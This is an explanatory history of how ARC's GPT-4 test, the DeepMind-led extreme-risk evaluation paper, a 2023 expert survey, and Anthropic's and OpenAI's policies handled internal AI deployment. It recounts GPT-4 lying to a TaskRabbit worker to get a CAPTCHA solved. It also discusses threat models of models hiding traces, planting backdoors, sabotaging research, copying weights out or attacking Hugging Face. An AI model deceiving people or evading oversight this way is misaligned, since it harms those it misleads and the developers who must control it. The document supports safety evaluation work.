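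## How tests, an expert survey and company policies of 2023 treated internal use

OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher meant giving sensitive work to an AI system before anyone could be sure it was safe. In 2023, AI companies and outside researchers began to say which dangerous abilities they would test for, and when in a model's development. They widely agreed on testing before public release and gave a good deal of attention to training, but much less to the stage in between, when a company's own staff start using a model in their work.

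### The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4

Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI, led its evaluations team, ARC Evals. Barnes wrote in March 2023 that existing AI systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly. OpenAI had given her team early access to several versions of GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help.

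OpenAI described the set-up in the safety document it published with GPT-4. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then asked whether this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop if it started on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model provider. The tasks included tricking a particular person into giving up a password, installing another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the server it was using.

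The researchers told the model that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down, then worked through each task with it step by step. They ran its commands on a real server and gave it the results, ready to step in if it tried anything unsafe. The targets of its password scams were volunteers or ARC staff playing a role. When the model failed, the researchers sometimes corrected its mistake to see how close it had come to succeeding.

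In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had trouble seeing the images. The worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 had no good way to use the web at the time, so a researcher acted as its browser and copied its messages into the chat. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes said she did not think this affected the conclusions much, because web-browsing tools for models were about to appear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) emphasizes the human help more, noting that a person suggested some of the actions as well as carrying them out. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent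 a suitable lie, but much weaker evidence that it could have arranged the job by itself.

ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. Barnes gave the example of a password scam. GPT-4 could list the steps, but it wrote about them like someone warning potential victims, and it planned to send the email before building the fake website it linked to.

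### What the test left out

ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge whether the released model had these abilities. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for either, so the test was more a trial of a new kind of safety check than a condition of release.

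ARC's test of GPT-4 was not a condition of staff use, as far as OpenAI's account shows. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022 but did not publish the date of ARC's test, so staff may have been using the model before, during or after it.

The lack of fine-tuning matters more for internal use than for public release, because a developer can fine-tune its model whenever it likes. In a fuller report that ARC's team published in December, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) thought it highly unlikely that casual users could, without fine-tuning, get these versions of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude close to surviving and spreading on their own. But they found that a developer's fine-tuning could make a model considerably better at such tasks even when the developer was training it for something else.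 The result was therefore less reassuring about use inside OpenAI than about use by its customers.

ARC's test also started the model on a rented server, which is roughly the position of a model that has already escaped or that a customer has set to work unsupervised. ARC did not report testing whether GPT-4 could get root access to OpenAI's datacentre, as in Shlegeris's story, or plant a flaw in the code for its successor. GPT-4 would very probably have failed such tests, since OpenAI's security testers found it poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. But a later model could be dangerous to its developer even if ARC found it unable to earn money or rent a server, because it may not need those abilities to break into the machines it already runs on.

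### Barnes on testing before the next model

Barnes went further than the test, telling Asterisk that a company should have to pass a safety evaluation before it builds a much larger model, not only before it deploys one. She explained that internal deployment, or deployment to early customers, "could be almost as risky as deployment to everyone". Her statement is the most direct about internal use of those from 2023 discussed here.

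She said the damage from most technologies tends to be limited because a person has to decide when to use them. An AI that seeks power can act without anyone making that decision, so having few users gives less protection than it would with an ordinary product. This reasoning applies no matter who the users are, which is why she grouped a company's staff with its first customers.

Barnes wanted evaluators to look closely at any model significantly more capable than GPT-4 and ask whether it could plausibly copy itself if nobody tried to stop it. This test was deliberately cautious, because in reality people would try to stop it. If a model might be able to copy itself under those conditions, its developer would need some other argument that it was safe. Barnes also wanted developers to increase training compute in fairly small steps and test at each one, rather than multiply it by a hundred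 at once.

One difficulty with her approach is that a model can become more capable after testing, because people find better ways to prompt it and build new tools for it. Barnes hoped to give evaluators a budget for improving the model before they judged it. The problem is especially difficult inside an AI company, where many of the people best able to build such tools work with the model every day.

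Some readers worried that the test was dangerous, since ARC was encouraging a model to seek power. In an online discussion, a member of ARC replied that the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the planned deployment of GPT-4, and that training GPT-5 was riskier still. Barnes's team was also setting up a board that would have to approve its experiments. The reply is hard to dispute for GPT-4, but it becomes weaker as models improve, because testing whether a model can escape requires giving it some opportunity to try.

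### Where Shevlane and colleagues placed the tests

ARC had tested one model at one company. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes proposed a general procedure in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to test whether a model could cause such harm and whether it was inclined to. They argued that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm were it misused or had the wrong aims.

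Shevlane and colleagues proposed that testing begin before the model exists. A developer would study earlier and smaller models to try to predict what the next one could do, then test the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results were worrying, it would delay or pause the training. It could then look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. They also advised companies not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, because such promises make it harder to stop.

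A second round of tests would come before deployment, defined as making the model available for use, such as in a product or through an API. Outside researchers and auditors would take part, and regulators might set a minimum time for the work. The developer would then give more people access gradually and keep testing, since users often discover unexpected abilities.

At the end of this discussion, Shevlane and colleagues wrote that even internal deployments of highly capable models "could require pre-deployment evaluation" for dangerous abilities and for alignment. They were thinking mainly of coding assistants for AI researchers and engineers, which might, for example, be tested for the ability to insert subtle vulnerabilities into code. This is very close to the backdoor in Shlegeris's story. But they suggested it only tentatively, as an addition to a procedure they had designed around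 products, and they did not say who would do the tests or what should happen if a model failed.

Other parts of the paper are more relevant to internal use than that single sentence. Its list of dangerous abilities includes breaking out of a computer system by winning over an engineer, and knowing who has administrative access to the servers. Its security advice treats the model as a possible attacker, along with thieves and disloyal staff. The paper recommends limiting the model's access to networks and tools, requiring two people to approve any change to the systems that train and run it, and verifying that nobody has tampered with those systems. If these measures worked, they would make a secret takeover of the datacentre much harder.

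They also wanted tests at several points because fine-tuning can hide a model's abilities, so a test of the finished product may reveal little about the base model. A company's researchers may well be working with the base model or an early version, so a good result for the product does not show that the versions they use daily are safe.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that a model that knows it is being tested may behave well on purpose, and that developers who train models to pass a test can no longer learn much from it. They compared this to Volkswagen designing cars to pass emissions tests. They also warned that a model might actually spread during a badly run test of whether it could. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face came close to this, since it began during a test of hacking ability.

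### What experts thought in the spring of 2023

Few people had reason to say publicly how much internal use worried them, but researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, asked experts about it between 26 April and 8 May 2023, in a survey on how companies trying to build AGI should behave. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

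On average, 85.2% of the respondents who answered a statement agreed with it, and the mean rating was 1.39. The statement about internal use was that companies should "treat internal deployments (e.g. using models for writing code) similarly to external deployments", and in particular assess the risks beforehand. It ranked 45th of the 50 statements, with a mean rating of 0.97. Of the 36 people who answered it, 28 agreed, 3 disagreed, 4 were neutral and 1 did not know.

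| What a company should do | Mean rating | Share agreeing | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training a powerful model | 1.65 | 94.1% | 51 |
| Pause development if it finds sufficiently dangerous abilities | 1.61 | 92.2% | 51 |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | 77.8% | 36 |
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.90 | 98.0% | 51 |
| Keep testing for dangerous abilities after deployment | 1.73 | 97.3% | 37 |

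These experts strongly supported precautions during training, so they did not think that danger began only when the public got access. They were less enthusiastic about precautions for internal use than about those for the stages before and after it. Only 27.8% strongly agreed with the statement on internal use, compared with 92.2% for a risk assessment before deployment.

The wording may explain part of the difference. Someone could want a company to assess the risks of internal use without wanting it to apply the same rules as for a public launch, because a company can watch its own staff much more closely than millions of customers. The statement was also optional, so the people who answered it may have differed from those who didn't. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. They suspected that the general wording of their statements had raised agreement across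 the survey, since a principle is easier to agree with than a detailed rule.

The mean was 0.95 among the 22 men who answered and 1.30 among the 10 women, but with so few respondents the difference could easily be due to chance. By sector, the mean was 1.10 among respondents from AI companies, 1.17 among academics and 0.50 among people from think tanks and nonprofits, and these differences could easily be due to chance too. Company staff showed no sign of being especially opposed to rules on internal use. They were somewhat less keen than the others on pausing dangerous training, with a mean of 1.36 compared with 1.91, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

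Schuett and colleagues also invited respondents to suggest practices the survey had missed. One respondent proposed that companies track and report how well their models can automate AI research. None of the survey's 50 statements had mentioned this ability, which mattered most in Karnofsky's and Davidson's arguments.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Its testing schedule was close to what Barnes had asked for. During training, Anthropic would test a model for the next level's abilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months to allow for better tools and fine-tuning. A hundredfold increase in training compute,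 with no change in algorithms, would trigger three tests, at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting amount.

The first version of Anthropic's policy separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely having one, and it recognised internal use as a source of danger. It counted misuse by Anthropic's own staff among the risks of use, and its examples of the risks of possession included a model escaping by itself during internal use. But Anthropic scheduled tests according to the model's growth and did not set a separate test for when staff first used it. A model that passed its last test in training could go straight into use by the company's engineers, and the next scheduled test might be three months away.

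OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The company planned to rate models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and the ability to act autonomously. It also planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, so the same hundredfold increase in compute would involve at least six rounds of testing. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it was rated medium or lower in every area with safeguards in place. It would continue developing a model only if it was rated high or lower.

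OpenAI used "deployment" to mean releasing a model in ways that affect the outside world. A model rated high was too dangerous to release, but OpenAI could keep developing it, and the limit on deployment did not stop staff from using it. A high rating for autonomy covered models able to do open-ended machine learning work on a company's main codebase. Such a model would be extremely useful to OpenAI's engineers and would have the kind of access that Shlegeris worried about. OpenAI planned to tighten security and restrict access to these models, which would help against theft and careless use. These measures would help less if the model itself were the attacker, because it might need only a few engineers with access to the right servers.

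OpenAI and Anthropic later paid more attention to internal use. In April 2025, OpenAI extended its framework to important AI agents that it used only in-house, if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. By 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to judge whether its models had dramatically accelerated its own research, which depends on what the models do inside the company, whether or not they are for sale. OpenAI's revised framework did not prevent its agents from attacking Hugging Face.

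### METR and Apollo Research in 2025

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models shortly before release was not enough. It accepted that such tests make sense for cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users, but argued that powerful AI could harm the public while still on its developer's computers. METR thought dangerous germs and nuclear technology were better comparisons, because society requires strict security from the people who work with them long before anyone uses the results.

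METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves might steal the weights. Employees might secretly use a model for their own ends, and METR doubted that the public wanted a few people to make such decisions in private. AI agents might pursue their own aims by sabotaging research, copying their weights to outside computers or recruiting human supporters, possibly while still in training. Cotra and Shlegeris wrote about only the third danger, which, unlike the other two, doesn't require a person with bad intentions.

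METR also considered which decisions a company can reverse. A company can end the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from customers or stopping its staff from using it. But once the company has trained a model, it has something worth stealing for as long as it keeps the weights. On this view, the decision to train deserves at least as much care as the decision to release, although most safety policies focused on release.

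METR's description of those policies was a little too simple, because it named OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example of a focus on testing before release, but the 2023 version also included tests during training. METR was right about where the strictest limits applied. It recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous ones before "widespread internal usage", monitor how staff and AI agents use the model, and tell the public how they manage these risks. The word "widespread" is a sensible concession, since someone in the company has to use a model to test it.

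Three months later, Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report entirely about internal deployment. Stix and colleagues expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that built them, and thought that some would never be released. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that automated their work could pull further ahead of its competitors. It might then release less to the public to keep its lead, although the lost revenue limits this incentive.

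Stix and colleagues concentrated on two dangers. The first was that a company might unknowingly use a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues aims its developers do not share, for AI research or even safety research. The AI could gather resources through that work unnoticed. The second danger involves no misalignment. If AI research accelerated rapidly in secret, a company might gain so much power that democratic institutions could no longer hold it in check. Writers from 2021 to 2023 had said much more about the first danger than the second.

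Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use and decide which employees may use a system and for what. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise this. Companies would also give selected government agencies a description of each system before staff began using it, and plan with governments for emergencies. Stix and colleagues drew partly on rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, which can restrict access and use even inside the organisation doing the research.

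They admitted that very little was publicly known about how companies used their own systems. They thought it plausible that companies scrutinized internal models less than products, but had no public evidence either way. METR's 2026 assessment of four companies provided some, but only because the companies agreed to take part.

### How much the early texts influenced this work

The best-documented connection is through ARC, whose evaluations team tested GPT-4 and later became METR. In January 2025, METR argued that models could be dangerous before release. Kinniment and colleagues, who included Barnes and Christiano, published their report under the name "METR (Formerly ARC Evals)", and METR still lists *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) among its own research. Barnes had compared internal with public deployment in 2023, and Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, introduced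 her as METR's co-founder and head of research.

Stix and colleagues cite METR for the claim that internal deployment could carry significant risks, very probably referring to the January essay. They took their definition of internal deployment partly from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts. Their introduction relies mostly on forecasts by the heads of AI companies to argue that the problem is urgent, and it does not cite Carlsmith, Cotra, Karnofsky or Shlegeris. METR's essay does not name any of them either.

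The early writers are easier to find in the work of 2023. Shevlane and colleagues cite Carlsmith's report, but as an account of how humanity might lose power, not for anything about internal use. Christiano was a co-author, and they thank Barnes for her comments. Their discussion of situational awareness closely resembles Cotra's, but they cite another 2022 paper, by Ngo and colleagues, instead of hers.

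Barnes did use Cotra's language. When Asterisk asked whether her team also tested whether a model might want to cause harm, she said that a model's refusals would not reassure her much, because it might be "playing the training game". The interviewer asked her to explain the phrase. She did not mention Cotra, but the phrase is unusual enough that she almost certainly got it from Cotra's essay or from people who had read it. This is good evidence that Cotra's argument had reached the people designing the tests, but it does not show that Barnes got her view of internal deployment from that argument.

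Karnofsky and Shulman both took part in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The answers were anonymous and the statement on internal use was optional, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how either of them rated it. Their participation shows that the organisers considered them experts, but it does not show whether they persuaded anyone else.

The remaining similarities could have arisen independently. Apollo Research's scheming AI researcher closely resembles Alex at Magma, and the coding assistant that worried Shevlane and colleagues might have come from Shlegeris's post. But companies were already using models to write code by 2023, and Stix and colleagues report that AI later generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Anyone who saw AI writing its developer's software could have asked what would happen if the AI planted a flaw.

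In a 2025 submission to the US government, METR said that it had advised many of the leading AI developers on their safety frameworks. People who worked on the GPT-4 test may therefore have helped shape the companies' rules, but METR did not say which rules it advised on or whether any of its advice concerned internal use.
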